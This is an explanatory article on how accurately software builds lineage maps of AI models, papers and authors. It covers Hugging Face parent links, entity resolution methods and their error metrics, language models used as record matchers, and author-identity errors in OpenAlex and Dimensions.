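# How Reliable Are Automated Maps of AI Model and Research Lineage?

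## What a lineage map contains and how its errors are counted

A lineage map is a graph whose points are papers, people, AI models, datasets or code repositories, and whose links record how one of these came from another or belongs to it. Researchers draw some of these maps by hand. The large ones cover too much material for anyone to read, so software builds them by collecting records from public websites and joining them. The company Hugging Face runs the main website for publishing AI models, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site had more than 2 million public models in 2025. Many of them started from an earlier model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them and publish the result as a new model.

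*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looks for public models descended from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. One of the flagged models, lxyuan/distilbert-student, classifies the sentiment of a text and has more than 655,000 downloads. It was flagged because it uses a file format that can run arbitrary code on the computer that loads it. The researchers found 24 models fine-tuned from it, 449 code repositories that refer to it and 82 web applications that use it. Only four of the 24 fine-tuned models had moved to a safer file format.

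The count of 24 child models comes from the base_model field, an optional entry on a Hugging Face model page where the uploader names the parent model. The count would miss a child model whose uploader left the field blank, and would include an unrelated model whose uploader named this parent by mistake.

Developers want to know what defects and licence terms come with a model before they build on it. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) adds auditors, researchers and regulators as users of lineage information. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses links between models to assign credit for downloads. In some of its analyses, a download of an adapted model counts towards the developer and country of the model it is based on. OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also uses data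 from Hugging Face, and its methodological note *Hugging Face* describes how it retrieves models and datasets from the platform.

### Points and links

Besides Hugging Face, the main sources are GitHub, where programmers keep code repositories; arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them; and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. OpenAlex describes its data as a graph of hundreds of millions of entities, such as papers, authors and institutions, with billions of connections.

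No map covers everything. *ArtifactLinker* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from popular Hugging Face pages, with 51,337 links among 14,053 models, datasets, papers and codebases, but it doesn't include people. *SemRepo* (Rafay, Susanti and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly 200,000 GitHub repositories that accompany research papers. To link people to these repositories, its software goes from each repository to its paper, from the paper to its authors, and from each author to a profile in a graph version of OpenAlex. It then compares the author's name with the usernames of the repository's contributors.

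A lineage map also links people to the papers and repositories they wrote, and papers to the papers they cite. A repository implements a paper if it contains code for the paper's method. The map links models to the datasets they were trained on, and datasets to the older datasets they draw from. In *OpenDataArena* (2025), AI agents trace the links between datasets. They read the papers, Hugging Face pages and blog posts about a dataset, identify its sources, and repeat the search on each source.

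Links between models include fine-tuning, adapters, quantization and merging. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, which changes its weights. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Quantization rewrites the weights at a lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for the descriptive files that accompany models, lists the same four relations. The uploader names the parent, or several parents for a merge, and the site infers the relation unless the uploader states it.

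A model family consists of a starting model and every model derived from it, directly or through other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the example of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Granite has 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized, and only two of the 18 have children of their own. The other 128 descendants are therefore connected to Granite only through those two children. If the link between Granite and one of them were false, that child and all its descendants would not belong to the family, but this would count as only one error.

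*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the structure as a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link runs from parent to child, and "acyclic" means that no chain of links leads back to its start. If a chain leads from one model to another, the second descends from the first and was partly shaped by the first's training data. A family without merges is a tree, in which each model has at most one parent. A merged model has two or more parents and may have inherited a defect from any of them.

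One model can also influence another without passing on any weights. Hong and colleagues distinguish 13 kinds of dependency, and most of them work this way. In distillation, for example, developers train a model to mimic another model's outputs. A model can also write training examples, filter a dataset or grade answers. Hong and colleagues leave out cases where developers reuse only a model's design, because they saw little evidence that this affects what the later model does. Strictly speaking, a derived model starts from its parent's weights, and a map that also includes looser kinds of influence has to mark them as such.

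### Wrong identities, wrong links and wrong types

Before software can link two things, it has to decide which records refer to the same thing. This task is called entity resolution, or usually author name disambiguation when the records are author names on papers. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, call its two kinds of error lumping and splitting. Lumping puts records of different things under one identifier, so that two researchers named Wei Zhang appear as one person. Splitting spreads one thing's records over several identifiers, as when a researcher who publishes under both a full name and initials appears as two people.

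The same problem occurs with models. Longpre and colleagues rank the most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025, and they list stable-diffusion-v1-5, with 2.4% of downloads, separately from stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive, with 1.1%. If the archive holds the same weights, the two entries are the same model, and its combined 3.5% would put it above DeepSeek-R1, which leads the ranking with 2.8%.

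Sometimes no fact settles what counts as a single point on the map. Horwitz and colleagues define a point as a model at one stage of its training, so one project can yield many points. Hong and colleagues treat a whole release as one target, for instance Gemini 2.5 with its Pro and Flash versions. Either convention is reasonable, but checking a map built on one against a list built on the other will turn up many "errors" that are only differences of definition. OpenAlex's *Data reference* acknowledges that its identifiers for works and authors reflect the organisation's own judgments about what counts as a single work or author.

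A map can get every identity right and still miss a link or include a false one. An uploader may leave a model's parent field empty, or name the grandparent because it is better known. Identity errors also produce many link errors at once. If software merges two researchers into one entry, that entry links each of them to the other's papers.

The remaining failure is a link of the wrong type, where two items are connected but not in the way the map shows. Hugging Face has many ambiguous links that can lead to this mistake. When a model's descriptive file links to a paper on arXiv, the site adds the paper's number to the model's tags, whatever the reason for the link. The paper may have introduced the model, or it may be the source of a test that the uploader ran. Laufer and colleagues describe these tags as pointing to "accompanying papers", which is a natural reading but a stronger one than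 the documentation supports. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026), a study of how well public records document open language models, found the same weakness in links from papers to code or model pages. The relation is often unstated, and the linked page may belong to a dependency or an organisation instead of the model that the paper introduced.

A case that Hong and colleagues traced by hand shows why the type of link matters. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that they avoided direct dependence on Llama, Meta's model family, because of its licence. Yet one stage of OLMo 3's training uses prompts from a dataset called OpenThoughts3. That dataset includes prompts from another, Big-Math, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten those prompts. With typed links, a reader can see that text from Llama reached OLMo 3 through two datasets, which may matter for the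 licence. If every link were labelled "derived from", OLMo 3 would be grouped with models that carry Llama's weights, although nothing in this chain shows that it carries them.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a map's links match the truth. Precision is the share of the map's links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that the map contains. Suppose ten models descend directly from an unsafe model, and a map lists eight, six of them correctly. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The map wrongly includes two models and misses four direct descendants.

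Evaluators have to decide whether a link must show the right type of relationship to count as correct. Suppose one of the six correct links reads "quantized from" when the truth is "fine-tuned from". If only parentage matters, the link still counts and the scores stay the same. If the type must match too, the link is an error and its true version is missing from the map, so precision falls to 5 out of 8 (62.5%) and recall to 5 out of 10 (50%). A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the evaluators used.

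The usual single-number summary is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Ignoring types, the map above has an F1 of 0.67, and so do two very different maps of the same ten children.

| Links listed | Links correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

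The shortest list contains only unsafe models but misses five of the ten. The longest list includes all ten, along with ten safe models. A security team would probably prefer the long list, since inspecting twenty files is not much work. A lawyer trying to show that a particular company used a particular model would want the short one. Cappelli and colleagues favor precision because false merges are hard to undo later, while split profiles are easier to repair. That is sensible for author profiles, but the search for unsafe descendants looks like an exception.

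Plain accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are right, is a worse measure than F1. Among 1,000 models there are 999,000 possible parent-child pairs. If only ten of these are true links, a map with no links has an accuracy of about 99.999%. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) describes the same imbalance in databases, where the number of matching pairs grows roughly in line with the number of records, while the number of non-matching pairs grows with the square of the number of records.

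The same arithmetic can make an error rate look low. *Author Name Disambiguation for PubMed*, which describes how a large database of biomedical papers distinguishes between authors, defines a lumping error rate as the share of joined pairs that are wrong, which equals 100% minus precision. Its splitting error rate divides the wrongly separated pairs by all separated pairs, most of which may well be easy to tell apart. By that formula, the four links missing from the eight-link map of 1,000 models give an error rate of about 0.0004%, while recall is still 60%.

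Evaluators usually count identity errors in pairs of records, so mistakes in large profiles weigh much more heavily. Cappelli and colleagues imagine an author with ten papers. Software puts five of them in their own profile and the other five in a profile with three papers by somebody else. The lumping creates 5 × 3 = 15 false pairs, and the splitting loses 5 × 5 = 25 true ones. If each author had published ten times as much, the same two mistakes would make both figures a hundred times larger, so a few prolific authors can determine the score of a whole database.

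Their alternative is to count profiles and authors instead of pairs. A profile that mixes two authors adds one half to the lumping error, a profile that mixes three adds two thirds, and the final figure is the average over all profiles. The splitting error is calculated the same way for authors whose papers are scattered over several profiles. In an invented example with six authors of the same name, a method that only splits gets an F1 of 0.63 on pairs, one that only lumps gets 0.38, and one that does both gets 0.46. A reader can't tell from the 0.46 which errors the last method made, but can tell from its separate figures of 0.31 for lumping and 0.17 for splitting.

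## How software decides that two records name the same thing

Most entity resolution software cleans the records, sorts them into blocks that might contain matches, scores the pairs within each block, and groups the matching records into entities. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the first computerised version of this process, which Newcombe and colleagues built in 1959 to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. Comparing every birth with every marriage would have taken about 3.9 billion comparisons, so they compared only records whose family names had the same phonetic code. They found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were false.

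### Cleaning and blocking

Cleaning puts raw records from several sources into the same fields and format. *Beyond coauthorship* (Choi, 2026) did this for 120,323 papers on transportation research, most of them from OpenAlex. The software first merges entries that have the same DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give a paper. It then merges entries with nearly identical titles if they also share a year and at least one author surname. The title comparison ignores extra words at the end, so "(Extended Abstract)" doesn't prevent a match. It also ignores "Part II", so the software could merge the two halves of a two-part paper.

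For authors without an identifier, Choi's software uses the surname and first initial, without accents or punctuation. This matches "Müller, Jan" with "Muller, J.", but it also turns Jan Müller and Julia Müller into the same string. Cleaning tends to cause lumping because it discards details that distinguish people. Writing Chinese names in Latin letters has a similar effect. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tests one matching method on both forms and reports a precision of 1.0 in Chinese script and 0.953 in English. Recall is higher in English, so the F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.89 and 0.88.

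Blocking selects the pairs of cleaned records worth comparing. A million author names make about 500 billion pairs. If software sorts them into 10,000 blocks of 100 names each, only 49.5 million pairs remain. The usual key is the surname and first initial, which puts "Doe, John" and "Doe, J." in the same block. The software treats records from different blocks as non-matches without comparing them. As Binette and Steorts point out, this amounts to assuming that the key contains no errors.

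An error in the key causes splitting. *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* (2021) gives the example of Wagner Luiz do Prado, whose papers appear under both "Prado" and "do Prado" and therefore fall into two blocks. Its data come from ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent ID number, and include 12,646 authors with at least two such forms of their name. Some systems try to repair the key. The method in *Ethnicity sensitive author disambiguation using semi-supervised learning* (2015) compares an author with two surnames, such as "Smith-Jones, A.", with the blocks for both surnames before choosing one.

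Others use several keys at once. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Walmart that converts each record into a list of numbers and retrieves the records with the most similar lists. On a set of music records, one search index missed 67 pairs that named the same thing, and combining differently configured indexes recovered only 11 of them. No later step can recover the other 56, however lenient its threshold.

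Looser keys produce larger blocks, which allow more false matches. *A Knowledge Graph Embeddings based Approach for Author Name Disambiguation using Literals* (2022) examines 50 false matches by hand and traces most to common combinations of surname and initial, such as "Wang J", whose blocks are huge.

### Scoring a pair

The scoring step gives each pair of records a number for how likely they are to match. The classic method, published by Fellegi and Sunter in 1969, needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability of an observation, such as "the surnames agree", if the records belong to the same entity. The second, u, is the probability of the same observation if they belong to different entities. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the documentation for the free record-linkage program Splink, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of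 coincidence. For example, misspellings lower m for surname agreement, and common surnames raise u.

Each field contributes log₂(m/u) to the score. The software adds these weights to the logarithm of the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before it has compared any fields:

W = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(m₁/u₁) + log₂(m₂/u₂) + …

The match probability is 2^W / (1 + 2^W). A weight of 0 therefore means a probability of 50%, and each additional point doubles the odds.

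Suppose two papers each have an author with the same surname and also share a co-author. All the numbers in this example are invented. The prior odds that the two names belong to one person are 1 to 9,999. Two papers by the same person share a co-author 40% of the time (m = 0.4), and two papers by different people do so 0.05% of the time (u = 0.0005). Surnames agree in 95% of true matches (m = 0.95). They agree in 0.1% of non-matches if the surname is rare (u = 0.001) and in 5% if it is common (u = 0.05).

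| | Rare surname | Common surname |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | −13.288 | −13.288 |
| Shared co-author | +9.644 | +9.644 |
| Same surname | +9.892 | +4.248 |
| Total weight | 6.248 | 0.604 |
| Match probability | 98.7% | 60% |

The evidence looks the same in both cases, but the software can safely link the papers only if the surname is rare. Even with a rare surname, if the papers share no co-author, the co-author field contributes log₂(0.6/0.9995), or −0.736, and the probability of a match drops to about 5%.

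Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. Software links pairs of records that score above the upper one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to check. Those checks can be difficult. Choi looked for researchers whose papers OpenAlex had spread over several identifiers and found 164 candidates, but only 14 were clear enough to merge by hand. The other 150 remain separate because, with weaker evidence, it is impossible to tell one researcher's split profile from two people with the same name at the same institution.

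Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, both among matches and among non-matches. Author data often violate this assumption. Different people with the same common surname may cluster in one country and in the same departments, so they're more likely than other pairs to share a co-author by chance. If that made a shared co-author ten times as likely among them, u would be 0.005 and the match probability would fall from 60% to 13%, but software that assumes independence would still report 60%. Binette and Steorts cite a 2019 comparison in which modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished poorly between people, but made little difference when they distinguished well.

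### From pairs to entities

Clustering uses the scored pairs to group records, with one group for each supposed entity. Identity is transitive, so if records A and B name the same person, and B and C name the same person, then A and C do too. The simplest clustering method applies this rule to every declared match, although some of those matches are false.

Suppose Wei Zhang has 40 papers and Wen Zhang has 30, and the software has grouped each person's papers correctly. One of Wei's papers gives the author only as "W. Zhang", with no affiliation. The software matches it to Wei's other papers, but also to one of Wen's, because nothing in it conflicts with them. That single false match joins all 70 papers under one identifier and creates 40 × 30 = 1,200 false pairs, even though the software never compared a paper by "Wei Zhang" with one by "Wen Zhang".

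Pavani and colleagues compared chaining with a cautious method in which each record joins only its best match. On a benchmark of 5 million records, chaining reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002 because common values connected unrelated records into enormous clusters. On Cora, a set of 1,879 bibliographic records, chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by joining records that the cautious method had left apart. They conclude that chaining is safe when precision is above 0.9, but on a set of geographic settlements, chaining lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 even though the cautious method had a precision of 0.994.

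Their remedy is to check each merger of two clusters. The software compares up to three typical records from one cluster with up to three from the other, and cancels the merger if any pair scores too low. This raised F1 on the settlements to 0.972 but lowered it on the music records from 0.540 to 0.277. *TransClean* (2025) uses the same kind of evidence to find false links after clustering. If a matcher rejects many of the pairs that a cluster implies, the cluster probably contains a false link. Larger clusters have more pairs to test.

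### S2AND, a learned system from 2021

Fellegi and Sunter's method gives each field a separate weight. Later systems learned from labelled examples how to combine the fields, but developers often trained and tested them on a single narrow dataset. In *S2AND*, Subramanian, King and colleagues (2021) brought together eight datasets of author names, covering subjects such as medicine, physics, mathematics and computer science. They matched the papers to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, so that every record had the same fields. On average, they could match 82% of the records. They removed pairs of names on which two datasets disagreed, and their manual checks found errors in every dataset.

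Their reference system compares only records that share a surname and first initial. A classifier made of many decision trees then estimates whether two records have the same author. It compares names, affiliations, email addresses, co-authors, journals, years, titles and references, and a neural network measures how similar the papers' titles and abstracts are. The classifier also uses how many people share a name, so it can give more weight to a rare surname. Unlike a sum of weights, decision trees can account for overlap between pieces of evidence. The classifier relied too heavily on names, so the researchers averaged its output with that of a second classifier that wasn't given the names being compared.

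The system merges two groups of records only if the average distance between their members is small enough. This method scored 0.900 on B³ F1, which rates the cluster around each record and averages the results. Chaining scored 0.878, a much smaller loss than in the Walmart experiments, perhaps because a chain can't extend beyond its block. Requiring every pair in a merged group to be similar lowered the score further, to 0.842.

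In their main test, Subramanian and colleagues ran the system on data from a source it hadn't seen in training. For each of the seven datasets that allowed a test of clustering, they trained one version on all the other datasets together and compared it with versions trained on a single other dataset. The combined version was best or tied for best on four of the seven and never more than 0.016 behind. Training on one dataset was riskier. A version trained only on mathematics papers scored 0.692 on biomedical papers, compared with 0.944 for the combined version. The combined versions averaged 0.900 across the seven datasets, while the rules that Semantic Scholar was using at the time averaged 0.784.

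### Language models as matchers

A large language model can judge whether two records match without training examples for the task. *LEAD* (Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 606 possible links between Italian academics and author profiles in Scopus, a commercial database of papers. It used difficult cases, such as two professors named Davide Rossi at the University of Bologna, one in electronics and the other in computer science. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, read the titles and keywords of each profile's papers and decided whether the profile belonged to the academic.

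A much simpler method did slightly better. It calculates the share of works cited in a profile that also appear in the reference lists of Italian academics in the relevant field. For the electronics professor, the share was 92.2% for the correct profile and 5.7% for the namesake's. A combined system applied this method first and used the language model only when the share was below 15%.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time |
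|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.7% | 89.8% | 93.6% | 5,381 seconds |
| Shared citations | 96.6% | 92.9% | 94.7% | under 2 seconds |
| Both combined | 96.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 1,842 seconds |

Tuccari and colleagues chose the 15% threshold because it worked best on these same 606 cases, so the results in the last two rows are probably a little better than they would be on new cases.

Language models had a clearer advantage in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and official registers from many countries. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 98.95%, against 91.33% for the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had been using. A program that always answered "match" would get 87.0%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Also, a third of the pairs are matches the system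 made automatically, for example by merging two records of a political office after an analyst had merged the people who held it.

The difference is clearer for pairs that don't match. By Smith and colleagues' counts, the rule-based matcher wrongly accepted about 62% of them and GPT-4o about 4%. Part of the gap arises because OpenSanctions sets a low threshold so that its analysts see every possible match. The rule-based matcher also gave a score of 0.98 to a pair of men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who were both named Khalid Mehmood, although their national ID numbers and fathers' names differed. The language models mostly erred by missing matches between names in different scripts or between records with small discrepancies in a date or number. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 95.45%.

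All of these tests use candidate pairs that somebody has already selected. In a working database, new records keep arriving, and the software has to decide whether each one belongs to an existing cluster. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested how cluster size affects this decision. They showed language models one to sixteen records of a French company and a new record that belonged either to the same company or to another with a similar name. Each record contained only a name, a city and a postcode.

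Showing the models more records made all of them more likely to accept the new one. Going from one record to sixteen raised the rate of false matches by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models, by 24.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22.0 in Claude Haiku 5.5. In Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the rate rose from 4.5% to 36.8%. That model also accepted 87.6% of the correct records instead of 18.4%, but mostly because it had become more likely to accept any record. When Han and colleagues tightened the threshold to bring false matches back to their original level, three of the six open models accepted fewer correct records with sixteen examples than with one. Prompt length didn't explain the effect, since repeating one record sixteen times lowered the false match rate in five of the six models.

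One false match also makes others more likely. When a cluster contained three correct records and one from another company, Qwen3-32B accepted 64.9% of that other company's further records, compared with 33.0% when all four records were correct. Han and colleagues didn't test author names, but a surname, an initial and a paper title may be similarly weak evidence, in which case other people's papers would tend to be assigned to prolific authors. With Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a single record with its full address was enough to identify the company, larger clusters didn't make the models accept records more readily, but one false match still made others more likely. Han and colleagues also had the open models sort incoming records of similarly named French companies into clusters, and setting the threshold on labelled data raised recall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 in five of the models,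 with no detectable loss of precision.

Cost is another reason to keep the older steps. Pavani and colleagues estimate that comparing records with a language model costs about $450 per million pairs. At that rate, the 49.5 million pairs in the blocking example above would cost about $22,000, and all 500 billion pairs would cost $225 million. Their method uses the language model only to label training examples for a smaller matcher, which costs $12 per million pairs.

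### Why model names are harder

Methods designed for personal names can fail on the names of AI models. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, found 148 naming practices among 52,227 language models. Removing punctuation is harmless in most surnames, but in ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1, a model in their study, it would turn version 1.1 into 11. A one-character difference between two surnames may well be a spelling mistake, but between two model names it often marks a different version.

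A model can also change while its name stays the same. Ajibode and colleagues found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared neither in the version given in the model's name nor in its documentation. A map that identifies models by name alone would treat the old and new weights as the same model.

Re-uploads cause the opposite problem. The same user published test_classifier and emotion_text_classifier, which have the same parent model and almost identical configurations, but their names hardly suggest a connection. Software can detect that two uploads contain exactly the same file by comparing their checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. The checksums no longer match if somebody saves the same weights in a different file format, and no such test exists for authors.

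Papers usually keep the author names they were published with, but owners can rename or delete model repositories. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the owner's name and the model's name, so a map built from data collected before and after a renaming may list the same model twice. When an owner deletes a parent model, its children's base_model fields may still give the old address, but there is no longer a page to check them against. If a different model later appears at that address, the old links will point to the wrong parent.

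Many model names indicate a family without identifying the parent. Ajibode and colleagues mention llama-2-finetune, whose name suggests that somebody fine-tuned Llama 2. Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, each with a base version and a chat version, so there are at least six possible parents. The address Ajibode and colleagues give for llama-2-finetune is in Hugging Face's dataset section, so it may not be a model. Only 17% of the derived models in their study had names that described how the developer had modified the parent.

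Sharing a family name is also weak evidence that two uploads are the same model. Ajibode and colleagues traced all 52,227 models to 299 base models. If each base model had the same number of descendants, two models picked at random would belong to the same family about 0.3% of the time, three times the u of the rare surname in the example above. The real figure must be higher, because a few families are much larger than the rest.

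Chaining matches together is particularly risky with models. Binette and colleagues can treat matches between patent records as transitive because matching records name the same inventor. Similarity between models isn't transitive, because each fine-tuned model may closely resemble its parent while the differences add up over generations. Software that treated each close resemblance as a match could put a whole model family under one identifier.

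## Errors in author identity, and whose names they affect

Lineage maps that include people often copy author records from an existing database, along with its errors. OpenAlex is a common choice because its data are free to use. Its homepage has suggested Claudia Goldin, the 2023 Nobel laureate in economics, as an example author search. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, searched for her in November 2025 and found her publications split across three profiles. Users can ask OpenAlex to correct a profile, but one request from 27 August was still open on 30 November.

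Measuring how often this happens requires a reliable list of who wrote what. Many universities keep one, because they need publication records for promotions, reports to funders and public profile pages.

### OpenAlex and Dimensions at 30 institutions

Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, used such records from 30 institutions to compare OpenAlex with a competing database, Dimensions. Dimensions did better on all four tests, which compared the databases as they stood in late October 2026. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions and funded the study. Digital Science also owns Symplectic Elements, the software in which the 30 institutions keep their records.

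Those records aren't fully independent of Dimensions. Elements searches outside sources for papers that might belong to a member of staff, and the researcher or a colleague decides which ones to accept. Institutions can license Dimensions as one of these sources, but Elements doesn't search OpenAlex. A paper that Dimensions attributes correctly may therefore have a better chance of entering the record. Researchers can also have Elements accept every paper under their Dimensions identifier, and any paper wrongly listed there would then enter the record as confirmed. Porter acknowledges both problems and proposes repeating the comparison at institutions that don't license Dimensions. This would need the institutions' help, because only they know whether they license it.

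Two of the tests use the institutions' records. In the first, Porter took the journal articles each database attributes to a researcher and checked whether the institution's record links them to the same person.

| | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions to matched researchers | 7.12 million | 5.65 million |
| Confirmed by the institution | 50.4% | 69.6% |
| Paper in the institution's records, but not linked to this researcher | 3.0% | 3.7% |
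| Paper absent from the institution's records | 46.6% | 26.7% |

An unconfirmed attribution may still be correct, because the researcher may have written the paper without anyone adding it to the record. Each database's true precision is therefore probably higher than its confirmed share. Porter hasn't measured how many of the papers missing from the record were wrongly attributed, and wants someone to check a sample by hand before anyone relies on the findings.

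The difference seems to come from suspicious identifiers, which either span more than 40 institutions or aren't the researcher's best match. About 69% of OpenAlex's absent papers are under such identifiers, including nearly all of its excess over Dimensions, where the share is 35%. Each database also has roughly a million absent papers under ordinary identifiers. Gaps in the institutions' records could explain much of that million, and they should affect both databases about equally.

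In the second test, Porter kept an identifier only if the institution confirmed a minimum share of the papers listed under it. A minimum of half removed 58% of OpenAlex's remaining absent papers and only 6% of its confirmed ones, so a user with access to good records can filter out many of the worst profiles. OpenAlex still had fewer acceptable profiles than Dimensions at every institution, typically about 11% fewer.

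The other two tests need only public data. One starts with researchers whose ORCID record lists exactly the same papers as their Dimensions profile. Porter treats that list as correct and compares it with OpenAlex. Lumping can only add papers to a profile, so a database that lumps should have too many papers more often than too few. OpenAlex had too many for 39.2% of these researchers and too few for 23.3%. When Porter swapped the roles of the databases, Dimensions had too many for 12.9% and too few for 9.9%. However, the test partly compares Dimensions with its own input, because Dimensions uses ORCID records to build its profiles, while OpenAlex uses only the ORCID numbers that accompany individual papers.

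The last test counts the institutions attached to each identifier. OpenAlex has 137,947 identifiers with more than 40 institutions, and Dimensions has 4,166. Such high counts suggest lumping, since hardly anyone works at that many institutions, but wrong affiliations could also produce them. Borrego and Urbano found eight incorrect past institutions on one of their own OpenAlex profiles and 11 on the other. For one paper, OpenAlex's software had added institutions named in the funding statement, as well as an unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company. Porter removed papers on which every author is listed with every institution, but this wouldn't catch such cases.

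The institutions' records also show splitting. OpenAlex splits 35.1% of the matched researchers across several identifiers, and Dimensions splits 19.6%. OpenAlex gives every author on every paper an identifier, so 56.3% of its identifiers have a single publication, and these might have inflated its figure. Porter therefore recounted, treating researchers as split only if at least two of their identifiers had more than one publication each. The rates fell only slightly, to 32.8% and 18.7%.

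These figures leave out some of the hardest names to match. Porter excluded a researcher if two of their supposed identifiers appeared on the same paper, because one of the identifiers must belong to somebody else, usually a co-author with the same surname. The excluded researchers made up only 2.1% of those matched to OpenAlex, but they averaged 647 papers each, compared with 91 for the others. Institutions confirmed 36.4% of those papers. Including these researchers would lower the confirmed shares to 48.6% for OpenAlex and 68.5% for Dimensions.

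OpenAlex is especially likely to leave recent papers out of their authors' existing profiles. In the year from October 2025, Dimensions added 189,718 papers to profiles that the institutions' records had shown to be reliable. OpenAlex attributes 79% of these papers to the same researcher, whereas Dimensions does so for 96% of the papers OpenAlex added. Of the papers missing from the researchers' OpenAlex profiles, only 8% are missing from OpenAlex altogether, and 66% are under identifiers that OpenAlex created in or after November 2025. Of those new identifiers, 93% have three papers or fewer. A map that follows people by their older OpenAlex identifiers would therefore miss many of their latest papers. It isn't clear whether splitting one researcher's papers across several identifiers became more common in late 2025, because OpenAlex reset most of its earlier creation dates that October.

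### Authors from China, the United States and Europe

Porter's study can't show how error rates vary around the world, because 28 of its 30 institutions are in mainly English-speaking research systems. Zhao and Chen (2025) set out to measure this variation in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*. They took 900 authors each from China, the United States and Europe who had published in leading journals between 2019 and 2023. They used language models with web search to determine which papers belonged to each author, then compared the results with OpenAlex and with the identifiers of Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science.

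| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with several Clarivate identifiers | 147 | 104 | 104 |
| Clarivate identifiers covering several people | 40 | 5 | 171 |

Europe has more than four times as many shared identifiers as China, the opposite of what we'd expect if common Chinese names were the main cause of lumping. Zhao and Chen don't explain this. One possibility is that the labels are wrong. Language models labeled whether two email addresses under the same name belonged to one person. If they labeled one person as two, a correct Clarivate identifier would look like an error. Zhao and Chen don't report how accurate the labels are.

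The three samples also differ in difficulty. Zhao and Chen identified 523 Chinese, 241 American and 269 European authors by working through ambiguous names, then filled the remaining places with authors whose email addresses already identified them. They dropped cases where the web search found too little, which probably removed some of the hardest names. Less seriously, the table of European authors adds up to 112 people with several identifiers, although the text gives 104, and the charts of precision and recall don't give exact values.

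For OpenAlex, Zhao and Chen counted 87 Chinese and 54 American authors with several identifiers. They found at least one paper in OpenAlex for 851 of the 900 Chinese authors, but only 657 when they searched by author identifier. For the other 194, OpenAlex had papers but hadn't attached any of them to the identifier that Zhao and Chen had found. They considered the first method more representative, but it mostly measures whether OpenAlex has a paper, rather than whether it lists the right author. The study is therefore weak evidence about either database, and the European figure needs an independent check before anyone bases a theory on it.

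### How names lose information

The evidence is better on how particular names cause errors. About 2,000 Han Chinese surnames are in use, but the 100 most common cover around 87% of the population, and Chinese people usually have no middle name to tell them apart. Given names vary much more, but only in Chinese characters. International databases mostly use Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, in which 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei". *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* found 81,177 distinct names in characters across 65,241 Chinese physics papers, but only 68,601 in Pinyin, about 15% fewer.

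The measured effect on accuracy is small. As the previous section mentioned, precision fell from 1.0 to 0.953 in Pinyin, and recall was about 0.81 either way. These figures come from just 80 pairs of records labelled by two people, and two wrong matches out of 43 would give the Pinyin precision. The test also probably understates the damage, because both records in each pair had the same name in characters. It therefore did not show whether the software could tell 王伟 from 王威 once both had become "Wang Wei".

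Reducing given names to initials discards even more. Many studies of scientific collaboration have treated everyone with the same surname and initials as one person, on the assumption that the errors hardly matter. Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, tested this assumption on papers from 2012. They identified the authors from full names, co-authors, affiliations and email addresses, and checked doubtful cases manually. Then they counted how many of these authors the initials-only methods had merged with someone else or split into several people.

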